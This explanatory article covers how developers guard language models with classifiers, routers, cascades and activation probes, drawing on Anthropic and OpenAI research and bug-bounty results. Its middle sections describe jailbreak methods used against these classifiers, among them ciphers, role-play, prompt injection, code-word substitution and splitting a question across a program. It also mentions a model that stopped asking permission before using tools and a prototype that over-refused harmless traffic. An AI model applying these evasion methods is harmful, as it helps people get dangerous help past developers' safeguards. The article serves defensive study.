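# Routing requests to other models and external classifiers instead of fixing a model

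## How a request passes through classifiers and routers around a model

Classifiers and routers are programs that an AI developer places around a language model to control which requests reach it and which answers leave it. A classifier scores text for a defined kind of harm, such as instructions for making a weapon. A router selects which of several models will answer a request. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, use both in their public products. A developer can use these programs to correct what a product does without changing the model inside it.

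A language model generates text in small pieces called tokens, and its weights, billions of numbers set during training, determine which token is likely to come next. Retraining changes the weights, whereas an external safeguard, meaning a classifier or router placed around the model, leaves them unchanged. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (2026), from the AI policy institute GovAI, similarly distinguishes data filtering and further training, which act on the model, from monitoring and access control, which act on its deployment.

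Developers combine safeguards trained into a model with safeguards outside it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes how the company layered trained refusals, classifiers around the model, and detection of abuse outside the live conversation for GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it released in September 2026. So when a model misbehaves, the developer usually has to choose which layer to change, and there are decent reasons to change the model's weights last.

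### Why a developer may avoid retraining

Retraining takes time. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that in late September 2026 OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, an update that did not reliably stay within the limits users set, and released its replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months later. That gap is only a rough measure of how long a correction takes, since OpenAI had also paused training of its most capable models and GPT-6.2 included other improvements. But OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company's safety requirements slow the pace of releases. GPT-6.1 never reached the public, but when a model already in use has a fault, users are exposed to it until the new weights are ready, unless something outside the model catches it.

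Retraining can also damage abilities that didn't need fixing, an effect researchers call the safety tax, or alignment tax. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a study by Lin and colleagues in which training on human feedback reduced models' skill at translation, reading comprehension and question answering. It also describes an experiment in which Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a reasoning model (trained it further on a small, chosen dataset) with two sets of safety examples. Better safety came with a larger loss of general ability. Developers can reduce the tax, though according to the survey a slight loss remains. Lin and colleagues had the most success with merging models, and *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists a method that freezes the weights most important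 for reasoning during safety training.

Conversely, fine-tuning on harmless data can wear away a model's earlier safety training, according to *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025). Mixing safety examples into the new data helps, but with too many, the model starts to refuse harmless questions.

Developers can also struggle to predict what a round of training will do. GPT-6.1 Astra had become better at completing complex tasks but worse at asking permission before using outside tools, and OpenAI still had to investigate the cause, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. In a statement carried in ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness" when a task becomes difficult. OpenAI's system card for the replacement,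 GPT-6.2, the safety document published with the model, reports "regressions in jailbreak resistance", as quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* by the blogger thezvi. A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI system to get past its safeguards. OpenAI responded by adjusting which high-risk requests the model refuses.

Laboratory experiments provide stranger but less direct evidence. In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported that models fine-tuned on the narrow task of writing insecure code began to misbehave on unrelated subjects, an effect now called emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) applied thirteen such datasets to eight models and argues that two models with the same overall rate of misbehaviour may be misbehaving in entirely different ways. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect but found it highly sensitive to superficial features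 of the training data, which weakens the claim that narrow training causes broad misbehaviour. Earlier work had also suggested that a little corrective training quickly reverses the damage, but most of this recovery disappeared once Rao and colleagues controlled for the length of the answers. All of these experiments used deliberately bad training data, which a developer fixing a fault would not use. They show that small datasets can have wide effects, but not how often ordinary corrections do.

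A classifier has weights too, and developers retrain it when it performs badly. This is less risky than retraining the main model because a failed training run damages only the classifier. The main model can still write code and translate as well as before.

### The path of one request

Suppose a user uploads a security report to a chatbot and asks for a program that exploits the flaw described in it.

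Classifiers score the request first, and they typically check much more than the sentence the user typed. On recent Claude models, they check everything the model reads, including stored memory, connected services, web search results and files, according to Anthropic's user help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*. The uploaded report could therefore trigger a flag even if the user typed only "help me with this".

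If no classifier flags the request, it goes to the model the user picked. If one does, the developer's rules determine what happens next, often based on the kind of harm. The system may block the request or answer with a different model, which is called a fallback. In some products, a router picks the second model before any answer exists, while in others the system stops the request on the first model and runs it again on another.

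The selected model then generates its answer. It may refuse at this stage because it was trained to. To the user, such a refusal can look much like a block by a classifier, but it comes from the model's weights and would still happen if the developer switched off every external safeguard. While the model generates its answer, some systems also run an activation probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity without altering it.

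Screening the answer is awkward because chatbots stream text to the user as the model produces it. A classifier that needs the finished answer returns its result after the user has read most of it. OpenAI's moderation service for outside developers provides scores only once the full output exists, so a developer who relies on it must either hold the answer back until the check is done or show unchecked text. Anthropic's classifiers can stop an answer partway through, which leaves the user with a fragment. An exchange classifier evaluates the answer together with the conversation that produced it. This helps when a request has set up code words that make a dangerous answer look innocent by itself.

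Most requests end in an ordinary answer. The user with the security report might get one, or a refusal, or a fallback answer from a weaker model. When a switch happens, Anthropic's apps show a notice and a label with the name of the model that answered. If the user has turned off automatic switching, the conversation pauses instead, and the user can edit the message or send it to the weaker model. The weaker model has its own safeguards, so it may also refuse.

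Review can continue after a conversation ends. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that the company sometimes runs a slower, more careful classifier in the background, so that users do not have to wait for it and the company can still intervene if it finds something unsafe. The guide to the moderation service likewise suggests that developers send flagged material to human reviewers or act against accounts that keep submitting it. Such reviews may come too late to withhold an answer the user has already read, but they can prevent the same person from getting another.

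### Three uses of routing

Companies route some requests for reasons that have little to do with safety, most commonly to save money. A small, cheap model can answer a question about the capital of Peru, so the company saves its large model for work that needs it. This routing may make answers better or worse, but it doesn't correct a fault in the large model, because the company had no objection to what that model would have said.

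Developers also route a request when they judge that the model the user chose should not answer it. They can send it to a more careful model, as OpenAI does with some ChatGPT conversations that show signs of distress, or to a less capable one, as Anthropic does when a user of its newer Claude models asks for help with certain kinds of hacking.

Routing to a more careful model works only if that model behaves better in the conversations it receives, so somebody still has to train at least one model well. Routing to a less capable model relies on that model's limits. Even if a determined user talks it into cooperating, it should provide less uplift, meaning help beyond what the person could get from other available sources. Someone sent by mistake to a more careful model may find the reply slower or stiffer, whereas a security professional sent by mistake to a weaker model gets worse work.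 Which model counts as less capable depends on the hazard. Claude Opus 5 receives flagged biology requests from Opus 5.5, but its own flagged hacking requests go to the older Opus 4.8.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

All of this depends on the classifier's score. In OpenAI's moderation service, the score for each category of harm runs from 0 to 1, and a higher score means greater confidence that the text belongs in the category. The developer picks a threshold, and the system flags any text that scores at or above it. OpenAI warns developers that it keeps upgrading the underlying model, which can change what a given score means, so rules built on particular scores may need recalibrating. It also warns that a good refusal can trigger a flag because it discusses the harmful subject.

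A false positive is a harmless request or answer that the classifier flags, and a false negative is a harmful one that it misses. The flag rate is the share of all traffic that the classifier flags, rightly or wrongly, and people often confuse it with the rate of false positives.

For a given classifier, moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. The table below shows this for a hypothetical million requests, of which 400 are harmful. That proportion is realistic for at least one category. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports self-harm in 0.04% of the user prompts sampled at OpenAI. The other figures are invented for illustration.

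| Threshold | Harmful requests flagged | Harmful requests missed (false negatives) | Harmless requests flagged (false positives) | Flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 240 | 160 | 200 | 0.04% |
| 0.5 | 340 | 60 | 2,000 | 0.23% |
| 0.1 | 392 | 8 | 20,000 | 2.04% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.1 cuts the misses from 160 to 8 but multiplies the false alarms by a hundred. At the lowest setting, the classifier wrongly flags only 2% of harmless requests, but just one flag in 52 is correct. Harmful requests are so rare that even a small error rate on harmless ones produces far more false alarms than correct flags.

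A developer may deliberately flag material that is probably harmless so that fewer harmful cases slip through. This extra flagged material is its safety margin. How wide the margin can be depends on what happens after a flag. Twenty thousand refusals would annoy a lot of people, but if a flag only sends the exchange to a second, more accurate classifier, most of those users will never notice. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives this as a reason for letting a first check that uses little compute raise many false alarms. To reduce both false alarms and missed harmful cases, the developer needs a better classifier or more information for it to work from.

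The table also applies only to requests that aren't written to fool the classifier. Attackers rewrite their requests until one gets through, so a classifier's miss rate on ordinary traffic is a poor guide to how well it will stop them. Anthropic worries most about universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that work across a class of harmful requests. An attacker could use one to get help with every step of a dangerous project, whereas an ordinary jailbreak may yield only one answer before the attacker has to start again.

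### The first moderation classifiers

Safety classifiers for language models grew out of content moderation, and the two best-known early ones have since been superseded. The OpenAI classifier that Markov and colleagues described in 2022 scored text for sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment, with separate scores for the most severe forms of the first three. Because harmful examples were scarce, the team searched real traffic for texts that the current version scored high or was unsure about, which yielded up to 22 times as many undesired samples for training. For *Llama Guard* (2023), Inan, Upasani and colleagues labelled 13,997 prompts and responses, fine-tuned a small Meta language model on three quarters of them and kept the rest for testing. They put the list of forbidden categories in the classifier's instructions, so a developer could change the list without necessarily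 retraining, and they treated judging the user's message and judging the model's answer as separate tasks. The classifier's output began with "safe" or "unsafe", and the probability of that first token served as the score. Meta has since released newer versions of Llama Guard. In 2024 OpenAI replaced its earlier moderation model with one based on GPT-4o that also handles images (*Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*), and in 2025 it released gpt-oss-safeguard, which reasons through a written policy before giving a verdict. For the most dangerous subjects, such as chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic built constitutional classifiers, which are trained on examples generated from written rules.

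## How a safety classifier is trained and what the first ones stopped

Anthropic introduced its first constitutional classifiers in January 2025 to stop universal jailbreaks that could help a non-expert make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025, *Constitutional Classifiers*). The researchers reasoned that such a person would need detailed answers to nearly every question in a long project and couldn't check those answers alone. Anthropic replaced this design with a cheaper and more reliable system earlier in 2026, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* (June 2026). But Anthropic trained the next generation on the same kind of data, so the 2025 method is still a good guide to how these classifiers work.

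### Writing the constitution

A classifier's constitution is a list of rules in ordinary language. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the public announcement of the research, gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

Sharma and colleagues published the whole constitution for their chemical-weapons classifiers. The harmful part is short. It mostly concerns Schedule 1 chemicals, the most tightly restricted list in the Chemical Weapons Convention. The harmless part is much longer and includes some surprising entries:

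| Subject | Examples from the constitution | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | Producing a Schedule 1 chemical; getting around export controls | Harmful |
| Ordinary chemistry | Common medications; the chemistry of baking; school laboratory work | Harmless |
| Other crimes | Creating a computer virus; planning an assassination | Harmless |
| Everything else | Gardening advice; movie reviews | Harmless |

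The harmless rules improve security as well as convenience. The team's classifiers caught far more attacks when their training included examples generated from these rules, with robustness improving by over 40%. The threshold probably explains this. A developer sets it by deciding how many harmless requests the classifier may flag. A classifier that confuses school chemistry with weapons work reaches that limit quickly, so the developer has to raise the threshold, which lets more attacks through.

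*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from the company Astroware AI, extends this idea in a classifier whose weights anyone can download. For every harmful subcategory in its constitution, the developers generated a harmless counterpart with the same topic and vocabulary but a different intent. A classifier trained on these pairs can't do well just by looking for alarming words.

### Generating the examples

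To turn the rules into training data, Sharma and colleagues used a helpful-only model, a version of Claude trained to be helpful but not to avoid harm. An ordinary Claude model would have refused much of the work. The helpful-only model wrote requests in every category of the constitution, then wrote both harmful and harmless answers to each. Another model removed any refusals, since a refusal labelled as harmful would train the classifier to treat refusals as harmful.

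The team then varied the examples while keeping their meaning. They translated and paraphrased them, rewrote them in the style of known jailbreaks, and changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model), often combining several changes. Classifiers trained with more kinds of variation generally caught more attacks.

If translation leaves the harmful examples in many languages and the harmless ones mostly in English, a classifier may learn to associate other languages with harm. The HaloGuard developers therefore balanced their 46 languages across the harmful and harmless examples.

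Sharma and colleagues also added harmless text that contractors had collected, rather than real conversations with users. For the prototype, they had a model invent new attacks from descriptions of known jailbreaks. They dropped this source from the later version because its supposedly harmless examples were so close to the forbidden categories that the labels were unreliable.

### Training the input and output classifiers

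Both classifiers are language models fine-tuned to score text. Sharma and colleagues first tried instructing an ordinary model to act as a classifier, but fine-tuning let them correct particular weaknesses and use a smaller, cheaper model. They got the best results from a base model, which has learned to predict text but has had no further training. A model with safety training may already treat all talk of explosives as harmful, which is a problem when the constitution permits some of it.

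The input classifier reads the conversation inside a fixed template, which includes the question of whether anyone in the conversation requests or provides information useful for chemical weapons, or tries to teach the model a cipher or another code. The classifier answers by predicting how a sentence starting "The dialog was" should end. It should flag codes whatever their content, because the output classifier may not be able to read the coded text that follows.

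The output classifier has to work while the answer is still being written, so the team gave it a value head, a small added layer that produces a score at every token. The score estimates how likely the complete answer, including the part not yet written, is to be harmful. If the score exceeds the threshold, the system stops the answer.

Each training example has one label for the whole answer, and training penalises the classifier at every token where its score differs from that label. An opening like "First, gather your equipment" could begin a harmful answer or a harmless one, so the classifier can't do much better there than an intermediate score. It can become more confident once the answer gives specifics.

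In use, one high score is enough to end the answer, even if later scores would have been low. So the team wanted to train on the highest score reached so far. But then only one token in each answer contributes to learning, which can make training unstable. They settled on a blend:

training score = (1 − ω) × current score + ω × highest score so far

The weight ω rises steadily from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training. Early on, every token contributes to learning, and by the end, training matches the task the classifier will perform in the product.

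This design is somewhat less accurate at judging outputs than the sentence-completion method used for the input classifier, but the team chose it because it made streaming simpler. They also checked whether the output classifier stopped answers too late. They took 10,000 jailbreak attempts, cut each answer the classifier had blocked at the token where the score first crossed the threshold, and asked a language model whether the text up to that point was already harmful. It judged 117 of these fragments harmful, or 1.17% of the attempts.

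### Two months of attacks on the prototype

Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a constitution covering all four kinds of weapon. They recruited attackers mainly through an announcement on Anthropic's website and ran the programme with HackerOne, a company that helps organisations pay outsiders to find security flaws. Of the 405 people invited, an estimated 183 were active. Participants tried to find a single jailbreak that would get answers to ten forbidden questions, for a reward of up to $15,000. The team told them how the system was built and, for most of the programme, told them which of their answers had succeeded and let them resubmit once.

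The team estimated from usage logs that the participants spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The often-quoted "over 3,000 hours" comes from the lower end of that interval.

A language model graded the attacks by comparing each answer with a checklist of key information drawn from a helpful-only model's answers. An answer counted as a success if it earned at least half the score of a typical helpful-only answer. By this standard, none of the 113 submitted reports answered all ten questions, though nine answered more than six. When the team required the same level of detail as the helpful-only model, no report answered more than five. One attack that had seemed to succeed completely relied on an engineering mistake that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier flagged the answer.

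Simon Willison, who blogs about software and AI, was disappointed that the goal was a single universal jailbreak, because an attack that worked on only some of the questions would also reveal worrying gaps. There were many such partial successes, with more than 30 reports getting past the safeguards on the easiest question and four on the hardest. Sharma and colleagues reply that many high-scoring answers were less useful than they looked. Some participants replaced the name of a toxin with a vague word like "protein" and received general laboratory methods that happened to match the checklist. Others got very long answers that mentioned the right terms. The two examples in the paper support this, but Anthropic itself made the judgement that most of the successes were of little real use.

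The team also used a simple model to estimate how much partial success would help an attacker. Suppose a project has 50 steps, each of which must work, and a person with fully detailed instructions completes a step 95% of the time. With half the detail, the figure drops to 50%. The best participant answered six of the ten questions in full detail, so the team assumed full detail on 60% of steps and half the detail on the rest. The chance of completing one step is then 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 77%. Over 50 steps, the chance of success falls from about 8% with an unguarded model to about two in a million. (The team's own simulation gives a median reduction of 100,000 times.)

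A number like this is uncertain because it comes from a model in which steps are independent and nobody recovers from a mistake by asking a follow-up question.

 Sharma and colleagues offer the calculation only as an illustration.

Researchers replayed a tenth of the participants' prompts against different versions of the system to see how much each part helped block them. The prompts succeeded about 16% of the time on the helpful-only model and 14% on the ordinary model with its safety training. An input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding the output classifier reduced it to 0.5%. The success rate without classifiers was low, probably because participants had already toned down their questions to get past the classifiers.

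The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it useless as a product.

### The automated test and the fall in refusals

The team then built a more practical version that covered only chemical weapons. They tested it on 10,000 machine-generated prompts, which combined known and new jailbreak techniques. The classifiers cut the jailbreak success rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 4.4%. They also stopped over 95% of the attacks that used techniques absent from their training data.

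The team had discarded prompts that failed even on a helpful-only model, so the 86% doesn't apply to jailbreaks in general. They also chose the classifiers' thresholds partly by performance on their jailbreak dataset, so the 4.4% may be too low. And the prompts were fixed, whereas a human attacker would adapt after a failure.

The improved system was far less disruptive. In a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was not statistically significant. The effect was larger in chemistry, where the classifiers blocked 3.4% of a set of 1,000 conversations, on top of the 3.6% that the model refused by itself. They also wrongly flagged 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a test of graduate-level science.

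Sharma and colleagues estimated that the classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model, based on token prices and a sample of real traffic. The average exchange in that sample had about 19,300 input tokens and 600 output tokens, and the input classifier has to process all of the input again.

Several changes explain the drop from 44%. The team had set the prototype's thresholds to stop attacks with little regard for false alarms, but now limited how many harmless requests the system could flag. They also expanded the harmless part of the constitution and used a larger and more varied training set. Narrowing the subject helped too, but probably less, since the false-positive rate was still only about 1.74% when they applied the improved method to the prototype's broader constitution.

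The best results come from two different versions of the system. The participants spent thousands of hours attacking a prototype that refused 44% of traffic. The 0.38-point increase in refusals was measured on a later version, which they never attacked.

### The public challenge of February 2025

Anthropic then invited the public to attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by chemical-weapons classifiers. The challenge ran from 3 to 10 February 2025 and had eight levels, each with one forbidden question. Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and roughly 3,700 hours of effort.

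Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days of the challenge, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them, a two-person team entered as a single participant, had found a universal jailbreak. Another had a borderline jailbreak, which needed substantial changes for some questions and, for the last question, parts of the answer supplied in advance. The Decoder reported during the challenge that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak, which was Anthropic's position until it finished reviewing the entries.

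The successful attackers used ciphers, role-play, prompt injection (instructions planted in the text to redirect the model) and harmless substitutes for dangerous words, such as "water" for the nerve agent soman. They had advantages that a real attacker would lack. They learned from an automatic grader whether each answer was detailed enough, whereas someone trying to build a weapon would have to test the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in a real product it could investigate accounts that kept triggering them.

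Later testing confirmed that universal jailbreaks were rare but possible. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) had people attack an input-and-output system of the same design with 695,000 queries. The attackers found four jailbreaks that, on every target question, drew answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. By the attackers' own estimates, these took an average of 27 hours each to find. That much work is a serious obstacle for a casual user, but not for someone prepared to spend months on a weapon.

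Anthropic now also uses an automated system to find such flaws. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, in October 2026 the company met its goal of building an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all its bug-bounty participants combined. It compared the system with the results of bounties on its biological-weapons classifiers between April and September.

### Why an answer is hard to judge without its question

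The 2025 output classifier received only the model's answer. Suppose a user tells the model to write "water" whenever it means soman, then asks how to prepare soman. The answer appears to describe how to prepare water. The same words might answer an innocent question, and the classifier can't tell the two cases apart because the substitution appears only in the user's message. More training on answers alone won't fix this.

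The input classifier was supposed to cover this gap by flagging any attempt to set up a code, but attackers could hide the attempt. Cunningham and colleagues describe one attack in which the user scatters pieces of a forbidden question through a computer program, then asks the model to assemble the question and answer it in a disguised format. The input looks like an ordinary program, and the output classifier receives only the disguised answer. In another attack, the user poses a riddle about a chemical and the model replies in the riddle's terms.

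Attacks that split up the question and disguise the answer make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% on GPQA's hardest subset when asked normally, but 32.3% and 49% under two such attacks. Cunningham and colleagues worry about the gap between the two attacks, since attackers may find other disguises that reduce the model's capability even less. Anthropic's later systems counter these disguises with exchange classifiers.

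### Harms missing from the constitution

A classifier trained from a constitution screens for what the constitution describes, and some omissions are deliberate. The chemical-weapons constitution lists building a bomb and planning a school shooting among its harmless examples, because the team wanted a classifier for one specific danger. The model's own safety training, or another classifier, has to handle other dangerous requests.

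Other harms are missing from the rules because nobody thought of them. The training data then contains no examples of them, and the classifier will probably let them through unless they resemble something the rules cover. A low rate of successful jailbreaks is not evidence against such gaps, because the testers choose their forbidden questions from the same subjects as the rules.

One way to look for unlisted harms is to ask a more open question. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which Claude briefly assesses the safety of a conversation after each of its responses. Claude states whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm is involved and how urgently a person should review it. At a false-positive rate of 1%, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier rated as potentially harmful,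 and 94% of the high-priority ones. Anthropic has used the method since June 2026, and Zhang and colleagues report that it has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods missed.

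## How cascades cut the cost of checking every exchange

Anthropic's 2025 classifiers processed every exchange in full, which added almost a quarter to the cost of running the model. They also missed answers that looked dangerous only alongside the question. In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues described a system that addresses both problems. It saves most through a cascade, in which a check that uses little compute covers every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to a check that uses more. The team changed the old design one step at a time and paid outsiders to attack each version, so their results measure fairly directly what each change achieved.

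### Replacing the input and output checks

The team began by replacing the separate input and output classifiers with one exchange classifier. It scores the user's message before the model starts to answer, then scores the conversation again after each batch of tokens in the answer. The system stores its work on the earlier text, so it doesn't reprocess the whole conversation for each batch. The researchers needed no new training method. They ran their usual input classifier, fine-tuned from the small model Claude Haiku 3.5, on the whole exchange.

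If an attacker scatters a forbidden question through a program, the model often reassembles the question before answering. The result tends to resemble a cipher, which input classifiers already learn to block. Code words also become easier to catch once the classifier has their definitions.

To test this, attackers tried to get answers to eight forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The team called a jailbreak a high-risk vulnerability if it got more than five answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. Attackers found 13 of these in 695,000 queries against the old pair of classifiers, and two in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. At the old rate, 226,000 queries would have produced about four, so the new rate is less than half the old one, but the counts are small.

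The time attackers needed also suggests an improvement. Only one jailbreak got past the exchange classifier on all eight questions, and the person who found it reported spending 100 hours on it. Such jailbreaks took an average of 27 hours against the older system.

Anthropic's exchange classifier was harder to evade than the pair of classifiers it replaced, but it needed 50% more computing power because a larger model now had to check the answers.

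### What a cascade saves and what it can miss

The average cost of checking one exchange with a two-stage cascade is

C = c1 + e × c2

where c1 is the cost of the first check, c2 is the cost of the second, and e is the share of exchanges that the first stage escalates, or passes on. Cunningham and colleagues used a first stage about a third as expensive as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic. If the second check costs 1 unit, the average is 0.33 + 0.10 × 1, or 0.43 units. That is less than half the cost of running the second check on everything.

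The first stage is the cheaper check, but it accounts for 0.33 of those 0.43 units because it runs every time. That is about 77% of the total, which matches the share the team reports. Even if the first stage escalated nothing, the cascade would still cost a third as much as the second check alone, so a developer who wants to save more than two-thirds needs a cheaper first stage. If e is greater than 1 − c1/c2, which is two-thirds in this example, the cascade costs more than running the second check alone.

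A similar formula limits what a cascade can catch. Recall is the share of harmful exchanges that a system catches, and for a cascade in which only the second stage can block an exchange,

recall = r1 × r2

Here r1 is the share of harmful exchanges that the first stage escalates, and r2 is the share of those escalated exchanges that the second stage flags. If r1 is 90% and r2 is 95%, the cascade catches 85.5% of harmful exchanges. A perfect second stage would raise this only to 90%, because it never receives the other 10%. The developer has to measure r2 on the harmful exchanges that were escalated, because these may be easier or harder to recognise than harmful exchanges in general.

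False-positive rates multiply in the same way, so the first stage can flag many harmless requests without the whole cascade doing so. In the earlier example of a million requests, a classifier at its lowest threshold flagged 392 of the 400 harmful requests and 20,000 harmless ones. Suppose all of these go to a second classifier that catches 95% of the harmful requests it receives and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. The cascade then catches 372 harmful requests and raises 200 false alarms. At its highest threshold, the first classifier alone also raised 200 false alarms but caught only 240 harmful requests.

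Cunningham and colleagues set their first stage to flag the vast majority of attacks from earlier tests. The attackers then found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, almost exactly the rate for the single exchange classifier. The cascade's computing cost was lower by a factor of 5.4. A newer second-stage model accounted for a factor of three, which leaves about 1.8 for the cascade and other changes. (The rounded figures in the cost formula would predict 2.3.)

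No participant in the bounty programme found a jailbreak that got the model to answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unguarded model would. Expert attackers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks, but doing so took a lot of effort and automated tools.

### How an activation probe works

The team used activation probes so that the first stage would need much less compute. As a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which later layers use. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score. The main model computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds only its own arithmetic.

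Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe covering every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion weights would need about eight billion operations, over 20,000 times as many.

Each training example has one label for the whole exchange, as with the 2025 output classifier, so ordinary training would push the probe towards an uncertain score on an innocent opening. The team made two changes to deal with this.

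They first averaged the probe's scores over 16 consecutive tokens, so that one odd word couldn't trigger a flag. In use, the probe keeps a running average that favours recent tokens, because this requires storing only one number.

They also gave high-scoring tokens far more influence on training. If z is the averaged score at a token, with positive scores meaning harmful, then

weight of a token = exp(z) ÷ the sum of exp(z) over all tokens

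Suppose the probe's scores at three points in an answer are −3, −3 and 2. Their weights are about 0.7%, 0.7% and 98.7%. If the exchange is harmful, the penalty depends almost entirely on the last score, which is correct, so scoring the opening as harmless adds very little to the penalty. If the exchange is harmless, the last score is a false alarm with nearly all the weight, so the penalty is large. This weighting suits a system in which a single high score is enough to stop an answer.

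Each change helped by itself, and the two worked best together. The combination also beat the 2025 method of gradually switching from the current score to the highest score so far.

The team tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks. A probe that used every layer of Claude Sonnet 4 let about 1.4% of the attacks succeed. It beat the small first-stage classifier from the previous cascade and nearly matched the larger second-stage one, which the team had fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. But it flagged more harmless science questions than the external classifiers, a problem that matters less in a first stage.

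Adding the probe's score to the Haiku classifier's score worked better than using either one alone or combining the two external classifiers, even though the probe takes almost no compute. The likely reason is that the probe makes different mistakes from the external classifiers, which ranked the attacks more similarly to each other than the probe and the Haiku classifier did. The researchers chose how to weight the scores using the same attacks on which they measured success, which probably makes the result look slightly better than it is, but weighting the scores equally worked almost as well.

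Anthropic also argues that probes are harder to fool, because an attacker can manipulate a model's answer more easily than its internal activity. This may be true of ordinary users, but *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which targeted attacks defeated linear probes. Such attacks often require access to the model's weights, which users of Claude don't have. McKenzie and colleagues still advise against relying on a single probe for critical decisions.

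### Anthropic's production system

In the final design, a probe monitors every exchange while Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes its answer. If the probe's score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a classifier fine-tuned from Haiku 4.5. The system then makes its decision from a combined score:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

In a month-long trial on real traffic from December 2025, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges. Since the probe uses almost no compute, the formula gives an average of about 0.055 units, roughly an eighth of the previous cascade's 0.43. The team reports the same eightfold reduction.

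The final system uses over 40 times less computing power than the single exchange classifier. That figure includes the threefold gain from the newer Haiku model, so cascades and probes account for perhaps a factor of 14. Anthropic says the whole system would add about 1% to the computing power used by Claude Opus 4.

| System | Computing cost (old pair = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Share of real traffic refused |
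|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system flagged 0.05% of traffic, so more than 99 in 100 escalated exchanges passed the second check. Anthropic overstates the improvement when it describes this as an 87% drop from the 0.38% of the first constitutional classifiers. The 0.38% increase wasn't statistically significant, and when Cunningham and colleagues ran their own version of the old design on real traffic, it refused only 0.073%. The final system also refused slightly more than either the single exchange classifier or the first cascade. Its 0.05% flag rate includes any harmful requests that it was right to stop.

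Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours. Nobody found a jailbreak that got the system to answer all eight questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model.

Cunningham and colleagues call this the most robust system they tested, but one vulnerability is too few to rank it above the first cascade. At the first cascade's rate, the same number of attempts would have produced between one and two vulnerabilities. The rules had also changed since the earliest tests, with four new questions, higher rewards for universal jailbreaks and sample questions for practice. The evidence for the saving is much stronger, since the team cut the cost by a factor of eight and the attackers didn't find the system any easier to break.

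The researchers also found that bugs in the surrounding software can act as jailbreaks, however good the classifiers are. They recommend testing the system end to end.

### Screening by topic first

OpenAI's 2025 system cards for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 describe a two-tier monitor for biology that starts with a simpler check. A fast topic classifier determines whether the content is related to biology. If it is, a reasoning model, which works through a problem before giving its verdict, examines the content more closely. Cunningham and colleagues note that Anthropic's first stage instead screens for attempts to get dangerous help.

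A topic is usually easier to recognise than an intention, so a topic classifier should miss very little openly biological material, and r1 in the recall formula should be high. But a student's question about cell division also counts as biology, so the first stage has to send the slower model roughly as many conversations as there are about biology.

Disguised requests are a more serious problem for this design. If an attacker gets the model to describe a pathogen in the language of cooking, the topic classifier may not flag the exchange as biology. The exchange then never reaches the reasoning model, which might have detected the disguise.

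### When the first stage is uncertain

Several research groups have built cascades that escalate uncertain cases instead of everything above a single threshold. The first stage clears exchanges with very low scores, flags those with very high scores and passes the rest to the second stage. The recall formula needs an extra term for harmful exchanges that the first stage flags by itself, but the second stage still can't catch a harmful exchange that the first stage has cleared.

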